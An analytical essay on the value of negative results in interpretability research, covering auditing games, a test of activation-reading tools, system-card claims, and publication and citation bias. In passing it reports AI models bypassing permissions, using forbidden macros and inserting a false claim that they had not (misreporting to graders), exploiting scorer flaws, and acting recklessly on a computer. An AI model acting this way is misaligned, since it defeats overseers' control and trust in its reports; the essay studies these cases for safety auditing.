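The researchers had chosen these tools for their success in auditing games, in which an auditor looks for a secret or a goal that others have trained into a model. In one game, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

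Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover this motive without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in this auditing game, so these tools already had a mixed record before August 2026.

Secrets of this kind are unusually easy to read from activations. If a concept such as "tree" is strongly active when nobody has mentioned trees, it is probably the secret word. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, so a tool that only names it gives the predictor no new information.

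The way researchers train a model for a game also affects the results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the models' training data in an earlier draft did not include unrelated conversations, which made tools that read activations "unrealistically effective" at finding the secret word. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that auditors' success varied greatly with the training method. The most effective tools in that study used other models to write varied prompts.

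The games and CHIVE also measure different things. A tool can be good at revealing that a model represents a concept but poor at showing whether that concept caused the model's behaviour.

### Causal claims in system cards

A system card is a developer's published safety report on a model. In its system cards, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to investigate questions that are hard to settle otherwise, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

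In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) discuss a recent card's statement that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The statement describes a belief, but it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate. They conclude that people should treat causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive evidence.

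They also point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. For example, Anthropic told the model Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros (shortcuts in code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming it had not. The NLA's description suggested the model meant to mislead whoever graded the work. But anyone who noticed the false line would suspect the same thing, so it is hard to know how much the NLA added.

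Karvonen and colleagues tried such a comparison on four NLA case studies. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause and asked for five guesses. For each behaviour, the models included the cause suggested by the NLA in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The discoveries credited to SAEs lacked this kind of check. The comparison slightly favours the guessers, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and an auditor with three guesses would still have to find out which is right.

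A finding like this can be valuable even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it is at least 90% confident that the model is safe. In this invented example, the transcripts justify 80% confidence, and a reassuring tool output appears to raise this to 92%. If the output only repeats information already in the transcripts, the developer should still be only 80% confident and should run another test before release.

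### How closely the test resembles an audit

Karvonen and colleagues describe their test as a proxy and give several reasons why tools might do better in real audits. One is that most of the behaviours it covers are simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas system cards discuss more complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent complex behaviours more distinctly. However, they concede that failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for harder ones.

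Auditors also tend to focus on surprising tool outputs, which may be more informative than average. But if a tool produces made-up details, some of its outputs will be surprising because they are false.

A stronger objection comes from a comment on the forum version, evidently by Samuel Marks, the paper's last author. He is most optimistic about interpretability where experiments on prompts are impractical. For example, to find out whether a model refrained from killing someone only because it suspected a test, researchers would need a scenario realistic enough for the model to believe it. But in CHIVE, researchers can always edit the prompt and see what happens. Marks had still thought the tools could plausibly help, and he called the result "a negative update" on their usefulness and reliability.

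There is some evidence that NLAs can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the NLA's descriptions mentioned tests less often or about as often as before. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test also changed these mentions in the expected direction. But these results don't show that the suspicion changed what the model did, and the CHIVE result is a reason not to assume so. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested for such an effect more directly, by changing the activations and measuring the misbehaviour. CHIVE excluded such interventions, so its result does not count against them.

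Another limitation is that nobody knows how well a perfect tool could score. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. If a transcript already contains nearly everything that is predictable, even an excellent tool would appear useless.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The researchers also trained models on CHIVE's experiments, which gives some idea of how much room for improvement there was. They showed a model its own transcript, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. They used about 37,000 such examples for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

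Both models improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. On the full, unfiltered set of claims, they scored slightly higher than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. The transcript-only baseline therefore left room for improvement on that set, but the tools still did not help on the unfiltered claims about Gemma.

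The training also improved the model's answers on a task it had not included. Users asked the model who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. The researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not.

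Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, so the result does not show that Qwen had learned to examine its own internal workings. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they misled strong models because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

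### An early answer to the five questions

The result rules out a substantial benefit from these three tools when a capable language model uses them, without interventions, to predict how prompt edits affect everyday behaviour. It does not show that the tools are useless for finding secrets or for detecting what a model is representing internally.

So far, only the researchers themselves are documented as having changed their minds. If developers adopt their advice, later system cards should compare each tool-based finding with what a reader of the transcript would have concluded. It is too soon to tell whether developers will do this. In May 2026, before the test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to use NLAs in future audits to check whether models suspect they are being tested, and the result does not require them to drop that plan.

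Other researchers could have run a similar test, since the models were public and the investigations for one evaluation cost about $3,300 in Opus fees. But the NLA paper came out only in May, so a test that included NLAs could hardly have been run much earlier. Without this test, the finding might have come several months later, or later still if nobody else had thought to build the dataset.

No one has yet seriously challenged the verdict. A good challenge would be to train an activation oracle or an NLA on CHIVE's experiments, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest, and see whether it then outperforms the transcript. They have released the code, the trained models and investigations of five models, so anyone can test a new tool on the same claims.

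## Why citations and other impact measures miss this value

Much of the value of a negative result lies in the work it helps people avoid, which citations don't record. Suppose a safety team reads the August 2026 result on tools that read activations and cancels its plan to build another one. The cancelled project produces no paper that could cite the result. A team that goes ahead will publish something and cite the tools it built on.

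In a hypothetical example, twenty teams are each about to spend three months on a method when someone publishes a report that the method failed. Every team that carries on writes a paper citing the method, and half of those papers also cite the report. The teams that stop move on to unrelated work.

| Teams that stop | Team-months saved | New citations of the method | New citations of the report |
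|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 18 | 54 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The report gets the most citations when it persuades nobody to abandon the failed method, and even then the method gets twice as many. If the method would have worked, the months saved by abandoning it were a loss, and citations don't show that either.

Real cases are less extreme, because some people who change their plans leave a record. A team that switches methods within a project may cite the negative result to justify its choice, as in the lung-screening study, which used Grad-CAM instead of Guided Backprop. Projects that never start are the hardest to trace.

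### Methods that outlive their critics

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), a position paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan and others, collects cases from machine learning. One is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers. It has nearly 14,000 citations, but Schaeffer and colleagues recount that one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

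In another case, a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as the original. In a third, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked better than the standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He wrote this up only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it.

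These are anecdotes, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying on some because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. The citation counts are also hard to interpret. Some of the papers that cite Doc2Vec probably use it only as a baseline, and even a correct short critique would usually get fewer citations than the paper that introduced the idea.

### The penalty for a null result

Nobody can cite a negative result until someone writes it up and publishes it. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) tested whether researchers think less of a study because it found no significant effect. They gave each of 480 economists from 200 leading institutions descriptions of four studies.

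In one description, half of 1,188 low-income school leavers received $8,000 towards college. Some of the economists read that the money had raised the share who completed a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. Both versions gave the same sample size and the same standard error of 2.9 points.

On average, the economists judged the null versions 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, which implies a drop from about 57% to about 42%. They also rated the null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 standard deviations lower in importance. Journal editors and PhD students penalized null results similarly.

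In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers rated the null studies as 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though they had seen the same standard errors. They treated an equally precise test as if it were inconclusive, which is the reverse of the mistake Altman and Bland described.

Part of the penalty could still be reasonable. In the college example, the 90% interval for the null version runs from −3.7 to +5.9 points, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The other version's interval, from 1.8 to 11.4, shows that the money helped. A funder might learn more from that version, but this doesn't explain why people misjudged the precision.

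The study measured what economists expect to happen to papers and did not observe what editors do with them. Only 3.4% of the 14,087 people invited took part, and they may have cared more than most about how journals work.

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed studies from the archive of TESS, a US programme that reviews researchers' proposals for survey experiments and runs the best ones on representative samples of adults. The archive is valuable because it lists every study the programme ran, including those that nobody published. TESS also requires samples large enough to detect an effect of reasonable size.

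Of 221 studies from 2002 to 2012, about 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Most of this gap arose before any editor saw a paper. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and they were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones.

Among written-up studies, Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between a study's result and whether it was published. Their percentages imply that about 57% of the written-up null results were published, compared with about 63% of the strong ones. But researchers had written up only about 17 null results, so the comparison could easily have missed a substantial bias among editors.

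They also looked at detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen said they had dropped the project because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had given the project lower priority. The other two went on to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those papers would have seen the supporting results but not the null results from the larger, more representative samples.

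### Citation bias

Published null results tend to receive fewer citations than positive ones. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 52 studies of this bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported received 2.7 times as many (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7).

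A journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its articles, was also among the factors most often associated with how many citations a paper receives. A paper's citation count therefore depends partly on where it was published.

Citation bias can also favor negative results. The James Lind Library's *Citation bias* describes a 1995 study which found that reviews of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones. The reviewers may simply have preferred recent work, since all seven trials in adults published before 1980 had supported the vaccine and six of the seven later ones had not.

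### How much of this applies to machine learning

The TESS finding probably carries over best to machine learning, because it concerns researchers who lose interest before they submit a paper. Machine learning researchers can post a failure online without anyone's approval, but writing it up still takes time they could spend on something more promising.

The citation ratios are a poorer guide to machine learning. The evidence for citation bias was strongest in biomedical research and weakest in the natural sciences, and machine learning may not resemble either. Karl and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of null result in machine learning: a new method that fails to beat existing ones, and an established method that does worse than people expected. They think papers reporting the second kind are better regarded and get published more often.

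The sparse autoencoder (SAE) results of 2025 concerned an established method, so many readers had a reason to care. Fewer readers have a reason to care about a variant that a researcher invents and drops within a week. But if the variant is obvious, dozens of people may try it, and each will find out separately that it fails.

Karl and colleagues argue that predictive performance has become an easily measured stand-in for a paper's worth, though they don't measure whether reviewers judge papers this way. If reviewers do, they impose a penalty similar to the one Chopra and colleagues found. Karl and colleagues disclose an interest in the question, since reviewers have rejected some of their papers for uncompetitive results.

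Better evidence would require a list of experiments that people planned or ran, whatever the outcome. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they have results, would supply such a list. According to Karl and colleagues, preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves quickly and researchers want to be free to change their plans.

### What conferences have done

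In 2024, Karl and colleagues found only a few places to publish negative results. An online journal for them had become largely inactive, but two workshops were still running. One covered language processing, and the other, I Can't Believe It's Not Better!, was held at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences.

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to create a track that gives critiques the same prestige as other papers. Researchers could submit critiques of their own work or other people's, and those whose work is criticised could take part in the review. The track would also accept critiques of papers whose results are reproducible but whose conclusions are misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer this to reforming ordinary peer review, because reviewers have only a few weeks and NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025.

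Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track. No major conference appears to have created a track of that name, but NeurIPS made two related changes in 2026. NeurIPS credited neither position paper when it announced the changes, so there is no evidence that the papers caused them.

The first change lets authors submit a paper to the main track as a "Negative Results" contribution. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a 2016 paper showing that the usual explanations for why models perform well on new data could not account for neural networks. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines require a deeper analysis than a report that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. The result must also matter to more than a few people and contradict a popular belief, but authors do not have to offer a remedy.

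The importance rule comes close to a test of counterfactual value, because it favours results that change how people approach a question. The surprise requirement is less suitable. In the earlier worked example, the first test had a 65% chance of failing, and its failure did not justify moving to other work. The second test then had a 75% chance of failing, so its failure was less surprising, but that failure made moving worthwhile. A reviewer who followed the guidelines closely might accept the first report and reject the second.

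Reviewers also may not reward surprise in practice. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, some economists also saw a forecast from experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, a null result lowered the expected chance of publication by a further 6.3 points. When the experts had predicted a null result, the penalty was the same as with no forecast.

The second change is to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. It became an official track in 2026, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. Papers must first pass review at a journal, and they appear in its proceedings rather than those of NeurIPS. NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for presentation in December 2026. The track gives failed reproductions a more prominent place but covers much less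 than Schaeffer and colleagues proposed.

### Four ways to publish a failure in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have published negative results in several forms, which affect what a citation can show.

| Finding | Form of publication | Why people might cite it | Known change of course |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes do not improve on the baselines (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Conference paper | The finding, the 113 datasets or the improved probe | Two lead researchers moved to other tools |
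| SAE probes detect harmful requests less well (Smith and colleagues) | Forum post | The finding or the team's new priorities | The team gave SAE research lower priority |
| Sparse activations do not remove polysemantic neurons (Bricken and colleagues) | Passage in a paper about SAEs | Usually the SAEs | Anthropic stopped trying to build such networks |
| A new basis does not make language models easier to interpret (Apollo Research) | Paper and forum post | The method or its failure | Some of the team later studied parameters |

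Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* shows the problem most clearly. It made SAEs popular, so a researcher who cites it probably used SAEs or wrote about them. The argument against sparse activations is one part of the paper. Someone who read that part and abandoned a similar project would not add to the citation count unless they cited the paper, and even then their citation would look like any other.

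The DeepMind report, by contrast, announced a clear change of course but appeared only as a forum post. Academic databases mainly count references between papers, so they can miss much of the discussion on forums. Any difference between its citation count and the conference paper's would therefore partly reflect the form of publication, even though the studies reached similar conclusions at about the same time.

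The same team's earlier progress update contains smaller failures that are even harder to trace. Google DeepMind described these items as ones that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". The team tried a technique from Anthropic for reviving latents that are never active, and found that it worked less well than simply resetting them. A modified version was competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. The team also tried training SAEs on very small artificial networks, where experiments are faster, but one of these networks was too simple for the team to learn much from it about language models.

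Each of these notes could save another team days or weeks. The team that wrote them sensibly hoped to develop the more promising items into papers. But if researchers generally do this, successes end up in easily cited papers while failures stay in informal notes.

The 2018 randomisation test for saliency maps shows that a negative result can attract many citations if it gives people a reusable procedure. The improved probe could bring citations to the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues in the same way. Such citations measure reuse of the test or probe, and are little help in estimating how many people stopped using Guided Backprop or SAEs.

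### The Local Interaction Basis

The Apollo Research case is useful because the failed method was new and few people outside the team had a stake in it. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the simpler alternative to superposition, in which a layer has no more concepts than neurons but the concepts' directions don't line up with the neurons. If that were true, researchers could find the concepts by choosing a better set of directions, called a basis.

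A layer might have two activations, *a* and *b*, that usually rise and fall together, while the next layer uses only their difference, *a* − *b*. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method used as the baseline, ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. It would rank *a* + *b* first, even though that direction has no effect on the next layer. The Local Interaction Basis also measures how strongly each direction affects the next layer, so it would discard *a* + *b* and keep *a* − *b*.

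The method works backwards through the network from the output. At each layer it does the following.

1. It runs PCA on the activations, drops directions that hardly vary and rescales the rest to vary equally.
2. It calculates how a small change along each direction would affect the next layer, on every example in the data.
3. It rotates the basis to line up with the directions that have the strongest effects, drops those with almost none and scales the others by their importance.

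The researchers then graphed how strongly each direction in one layer influenced each direction in the next. To see how many of these connections mattered, they removed them, weakest first, for as long as the network kept a set level of performance. If the basis had separated the network's computation into simple parts, they could have removed most of the connections.

This worked fairly well on a small network that adds numbers and another that classifies images, but not on the language models. The forum version of *The Local Interaction Basis* reports that only slightly fewer connections mattered than with PCA in a very small model trained on children's stories, and that there was no improvement in GPT-2 small. It reports finding no interpretable directions or separate modules in either model, and calls the work "mostly a negative result".

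A commenter on *The Local Interaction Basis* guessed that the method failed because language models have more concepts than dimensions. The failure is weak evidence for this, because Bushnaq and colleagues had not proven that their procedure finds the basis with the fewest important connections. A better basis of the same size might exist.

They had chosen this approach partly because it was unlike the rest of the field's research. Few other teams were therefore about to try it, so the result probably saved little duplicated work in the short term. But without the paper, it might have taken years for someone else to test the idea and report that it fails.

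Some members of the team later turned to decomposing a network's parameters (its weights) instead of its activations. The failure may have contributed to this change. In the forum post, the researchers wrote that they saw value in future work on techniques inspired by the loss landscape, which is how a network's loss changes with its parameters. They wanted these techniques to make fewer assumptions, and the main assumption they named was that superposition could be left out.

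These statements show that the researchers had learned something from the failure and intended to continue, but they don't establish that the failure caused the turn to parameters. The Local Interaction Basis was already based on an earlier theory, by some of the same people, that the usual description of a network's parameters contains unnecessary structure. Their interest in parameters therefore came before the failure, and they might have reached the later work even if the method had succeeded on language models. On this evidence, the failure plausibly contributed to the later work, but counting that as a documented effect would give the negative result too much credit.

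### Asking people what they stopped doing

Public statements of a team's plans give more direct evidence than citations. The goals the DeepMind team stated before and after the SAE results show who changed course and roughly when, but not how much each of the parallel studies contributed. Dividing the credit among those studies still requires another method, such as Shapley values.

A team can easily manipulate such statements. It could credit an admired result for a decision it made for other reasons, or announce a new direction and carry on as before. Comparing the announcement with the team's later releases is a partial check, and in this case it shows that some SAE work continued. A larger gap is that few individuals publish their plans, so a student who quietly drops a project will not appear in the record.

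A survey could reach such people. It might ask which methods researchers had stopped using or decided not to try in the past year, in which month, and what had persuaded them. It should also ask what they would otherwise have done, because that would show whether the result changed anything. Franco and colleagues did something similar for more than 100 studies they could not find in print, emailing the researchers who had run them.

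Survey answers would depend on memory, and people might name a well-known paper instead of the conversation that changed their minds. Authors could also ask friends to mention their work. Exaggerating would be harder if the researchers had listed their planned projects before the result appeared. Low response rates would also be a problem. At the 3.4% that Chopra and colleagues achieved, a survey of 1,000 interpretability researchers would produce 34 responses.

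### Forecasts before and after a result

Researchers could also record forecasts before a result appears and again shortly afterwards. To measure the value of an SAE study, they would estimate how likely SAE probes are to beat linear probes on a specified test and how many months they expect to spend on SAEs in the coming year. The planned time is closer to a decision than the probability, which only measures belief. If 100 people each cut their planned time by one month and kept to their new plans, the result would have redirected about 100 researcher-months.

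The forecasts would have to be precisely timed, because several negative results on SAEs appeared within a few months and yearly forecasts would only show their combined effect.

A scoring rule can discourage researchers from overstating their confidence beforehand to make a result look more surprising. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who believes that SAE probes have a 50% chance of winning expects a score of 0.25 if they report 50% and 0.34 if they claim 80%. Scoring rules can't check researchers' forecasts of how they will spend their own time, because the researchers control the outcome.

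Chopra and colleagues note that social scientists increasingly collect expert forecasts of their results. In interpretability, the evidence of what researchers expected is mostly less formal. Smith and colleagues reported that they had expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, but readers have to rely on the team's own account of that expectation. Forecasts would help measure the effect of a null result, though the experiment with economists suggests they would not remove the penalty for publishing one.

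### Paying for useful failures

A prize or retrospective grant could reward researchers after others have had time to use their result. Judges could look for people who changed their plans because of the result, estimate how soon it would have appeared anyway, and check whether it held up. This would measure counterfactual value more directly than the alternatives, but it would depend heavily on the judges' guesses about what would have happened without the result.

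Deciding too early is risky. Schaeffer and colleagues mention two papers that won awards at ICML, another large conference, in 2022 and 2023 and then drew serious criticism. Critics argued that one paper's method for protecting private data did no better than a naive baseline, and a critic of the other paper argued that its main idea was eight years old.

LessWrong, a discussion site where many interpretability researchers post, already has a delayed assessment. Its annual review selects posts that have held up over time, and a 2024 post on the Local Interaction Basis became eligible only at the end of 2025. A community can therefore organise such a judgement, but readers may favour posts they remember and enjoyed, and a report that made them drop a project two years earlier may no longer interest them.

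Universities and funders could also count negative results when they assess researchers. *Evaluating negative and null results*, a set of ideas for experiments from the research assessment reform coalition CoARA, suggests that this would need people trained to judge such results and funders who recognise them before and after a project. It leaves open whether researchers should report all their null findings or only the most relevant ones.

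If funders rewarded the number of null results, researchers could easily exploit this by running tests too small to detect a difference. A funder could require an equivalence test, or evidence that the same code succeeds on an easier task. It would also need to pay somebody to retest the method later. Otherwise it might reward a report that led everyone to abandon an approach that would have worked.

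## Whether negative results count for or against interpretability research

Funding research that fails makes sense only if the failures help the field, and critics see interpretability's record of failures as a reason to fund other work. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for it.

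### The argument from the record

Their essay on the website AI Frontiers lists five disappointments: feature visualisation (finding out what activates a neuron by generating images), saliency maps, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and two studies of language models. In one, from 2021, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In the other, from 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

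Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders to scale down this research and plan on the assumption that it will not work, though they don't ask everyone to stop. They argue that models are too complex for explanations people can understand. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can follow perhaps a paragraph of explanation. Anything that short would leave out the unusual cases, where they expect much of the danger. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks has worked on himself. They compare it to forecasting the weather without tracing every molecule.

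Parts of the list claim more than the evidence supports. The essay treats the randomisation test as a failure of saliency maps in general, although plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed it. The newsletter version says that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, whereas the website version correctly says that it was giving lower priority to SAEs. Newsletter readers could have concluded that a leading team had given up on the whole field.

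The SAE example also supports representation engineering, the approach they prefer. The simple baseline that beat SAEs was a linear probe, which reads a pattern across many activations, much as representation engineering does. Their list is therefore better evidence about which interpretability methods work than about whether interpretability is worth pursuing.

### Replies from defenders

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, accepts criticism of particular techniques but thinks there is very little basis for calling interpretability itself unhelpful. He gives examples of analysis that led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining an image classifier to find a better one. Later, the discovery of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, led to improvements in another type of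 language model.

Potts also counts informal study of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. Interpretability can hardly fail under that definition, so its success is a poor guide to whether the next method for decomposing activations deserves funding. He also lists fields that people once dismissed, including number theory and neural networks, but the list includes only fields that recovered. We can't learn anything from it without knowing how many dismissed fields never did. His advice to judge each claim separately is easier to defend.

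Potts concedes a lot on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyse circuits or neurons to do this, and in August 2025 Potts still had no safety success to cite. There are now two candidates, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the probes on Gemini, both based on simple methods.

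Another defence is that publishing failures shows a field correcting itself. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to DeepMind's change of direction, calls finding flaws in one's own metrics "par for the course for a healthy research field". Several of the cases fit this. The probing team wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that its results had become "substantially more negative" than in its earlier post. Some of the people who tested natural language autoencoders in 2026 had also built them.

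How quickly a field corrects itself matters too. A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 essay on the field's history, complained that the field's methods keep failing at the same points and that the problems with SAEs took far too long to come out. The dates partly support this complaint. Researchers had the randomisation test in 2018 but didn't publish its results for SAEs until 2025, more than a year after SAEs became popular. Natural language autoencoders appeared in May 2026 and failed a demanding test that August. One early test does not establish a trend, but it is consistent with researchers having learned from SAEs.

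*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* offers a more ambitious defence, based on Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn thought that unsolved problems build up within an established way of working until they cause a crisis, and a better way then replaces the old one. On this view, polysemantic neurons ended the field's first wave, and disappointments with SAEs have put the second in crisis. The next wave might decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.

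This story fits an advancing field and one that merely moves from fashion to fashion equally well. To tell which it is, we have to check whether each wave solves the problems that ended the last. SAEs did split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. But if Cammarata is right that most neurons were readable all along, the first crisis was partly a misreading, and the second wave solved a smaller problem than people thought. The essay describes the third wave's advantages as theoretical so far.

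### One episode, two baselines

Some critics go further and argue that the cycle of excitement and debunking may set the field back, because researchers spend time disproving false findings instead of building on true ones. Defenders answer that each debunking saves future effort. Both can be right about the same episode, because critics compare it with researchers building on true findings, while defenders compare it with the false finding going unchallenged.

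Suppose a well-known laboratory promotes a method that does not work, and 100 researchers use it for two years. After someone tests it properly, 80 of the researchers leave and 20 carry on for another two years. Without the test, all 100 would have stayed for four years. Without the promotion, 10 researchers would have tried the method for two years and dropped it. As in the earlier worked example, each year a researcher spends on a useless method loses 0.6 units compared with other work.

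| What happens | Researcher-years on the method | Units lost |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion, no test | 400 | 240 |
| Promotion, then a test | 240 | 144 |
| No promotion | 20 | 12 |

The test is worth 96 units because it cuts the loss from 240 to 144. Even with the test, the field loses 132 units more than if the method had never been promoted. Without the test, it would have lost 228 more, so the negative result recovers less than half of the damage. Funders deciding whether to pay for tests should use the 96-unit figure, but judging whether the excitement did the field good requires the 132-unit figure.

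The second figure is harder to estimate for a real case, because it depends on what the other 90 people would have done otherwise. If they would have spent the same years on some other method that failed, promotion did almost no harm. The figure also relies on hindsight. If the method had worked, each year on it would have been worth 2 units more than other work, and promotion would have brought 90 people to it two years sooner, a gain of 360 units. Promotion was therefore a good bet if the chance of success at the outset was above 132/492, or about 27%.

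Testing earlier reduces the loss from a failed approach. If the test in the example had come after one year instead of two, the loss would have been 84 units instead of 132. In its December 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind admitted to "significant tactical errors" of this kind in its SAE research, which it thought would have gone much faster with practical tests.

Critics had asked for practical tests of SAEs months before the probing studies ran them. *EIS XIII* (May 2024) complained that Anthropic's SAE work offered striking examples but no comparison with baselines on practical tasks, and noted that people had been making this point about interpretability for most of a decade. It also scored ten predictions, made earlier that month, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. The predicted probabilities implied an expected total of 3.74 achievements, and the paper managed three.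 The seven it missed included using SAEs to find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. The predictions covered only that paper, and *EIS XIII* did not call SAE research misguided.

Promotion can also mislead people outside research. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes, and made the same claim in a letter to President Biden. Two people connected with the letter later admitted that the claim was false. *EIS XIII* partly blames Anthropic's publicity for such claims. Readers replied that Andreessen Horowitz was to blame, since Anthropic's researchers had said publicly how much remained to be done. Either way, a later negative result does not undo decisions officials have already made.

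An accurate account would also include the benefits that remained after SAEs disappointed researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, which describes tens of millions of dollars going into the field after 2023, reports that Anthropic still used an SAE to examine Claude Mythos Preview. When the model took reckless actions on a computer, latents for security risks were active. Suppressing them made the model more reckless, apparently because they were part of how it held back, so a developer who switched off these alarming latents would have made it less safe. Findings like this make the SAE episode less of a loss, though a simpler method might have led to the same discovery.

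### When one failure predicts the next

Past failures should lower confidence in a new method to the extent that their causes also apply to it. Suppose the methods in a field either all share a flaw, which gives each a 5% chance of being useful, or do not, which gives each a 40% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should give the first method a 22.5% chance. After three failures, the probability of a shared flaw rises to 80%, and the next method's chance falls to 12%.

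If a fourth method works, the probability of a shared flaw falls to 33% and the next method's chance of working rises to 28%, higher than at the start. The argument from the track record therefore depends on which methods count as interpretability. Linear probes are a clear success, but people who count only attempts to reverse-engineer a model exclude them and are left without one.

It also matters which flaw the methods share, because the possible causes predict different things.

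| Possible shared cause | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Models are too complex for short explanations | A method does worse as models grow | Use one method on models of many sizes |
| Researchers accept weak evidence | Early successes disappear under stricter tests | Use the method on a system that people already understand |
| The methods look for the wrong units | Methods based on other units do better | Compare different units on the same task |
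| Simple methods already do the job | Even a perfect method barely helps | Try probes built on concepts known in advance |

The evidence for complexity as the explanation is mixed. The Local Interaction Basis worked fairly well on small networks and failed on language models, as this explanation predicts, but linear probes work on very large models. Complexity may therefore prevent complete explanations without preventing useful answers to narrow questions. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that even the narrow answers can be certain, because that would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns them. This lack of certainty is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a model is not plotting against its developers, but a much smaller one for a company that wants to flag most harmful requests.

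Weak evidence explains more of the record of negative results. The BERT neuron, the Guided Backprop maps and part of the early advantage of SAE classifiers all looked good until researchers changed the data, randomised the network or improved the baseline. Jonas and Kording (2017) found a similar problem in neuroscience when they applied the field's standard methods to an old microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. The results were plausible but didn't explain how the chip works.

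Interpretability researchers can also test their methods on networks whose workings they know. However, a network forced to use a particular algorithm may be unlike one trained normally, and researchers can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network learned.

If weak evidence is the shared cause of past failures, those failures are a reason to distrust a new method's first good results until it passes stricter tests, but not much of a reason to think it can't work. If the shared cause is complexity, they would be a reason to doubt that anyone can reverse-engineer a whole model, and better tests would only confirm the failure sooner.

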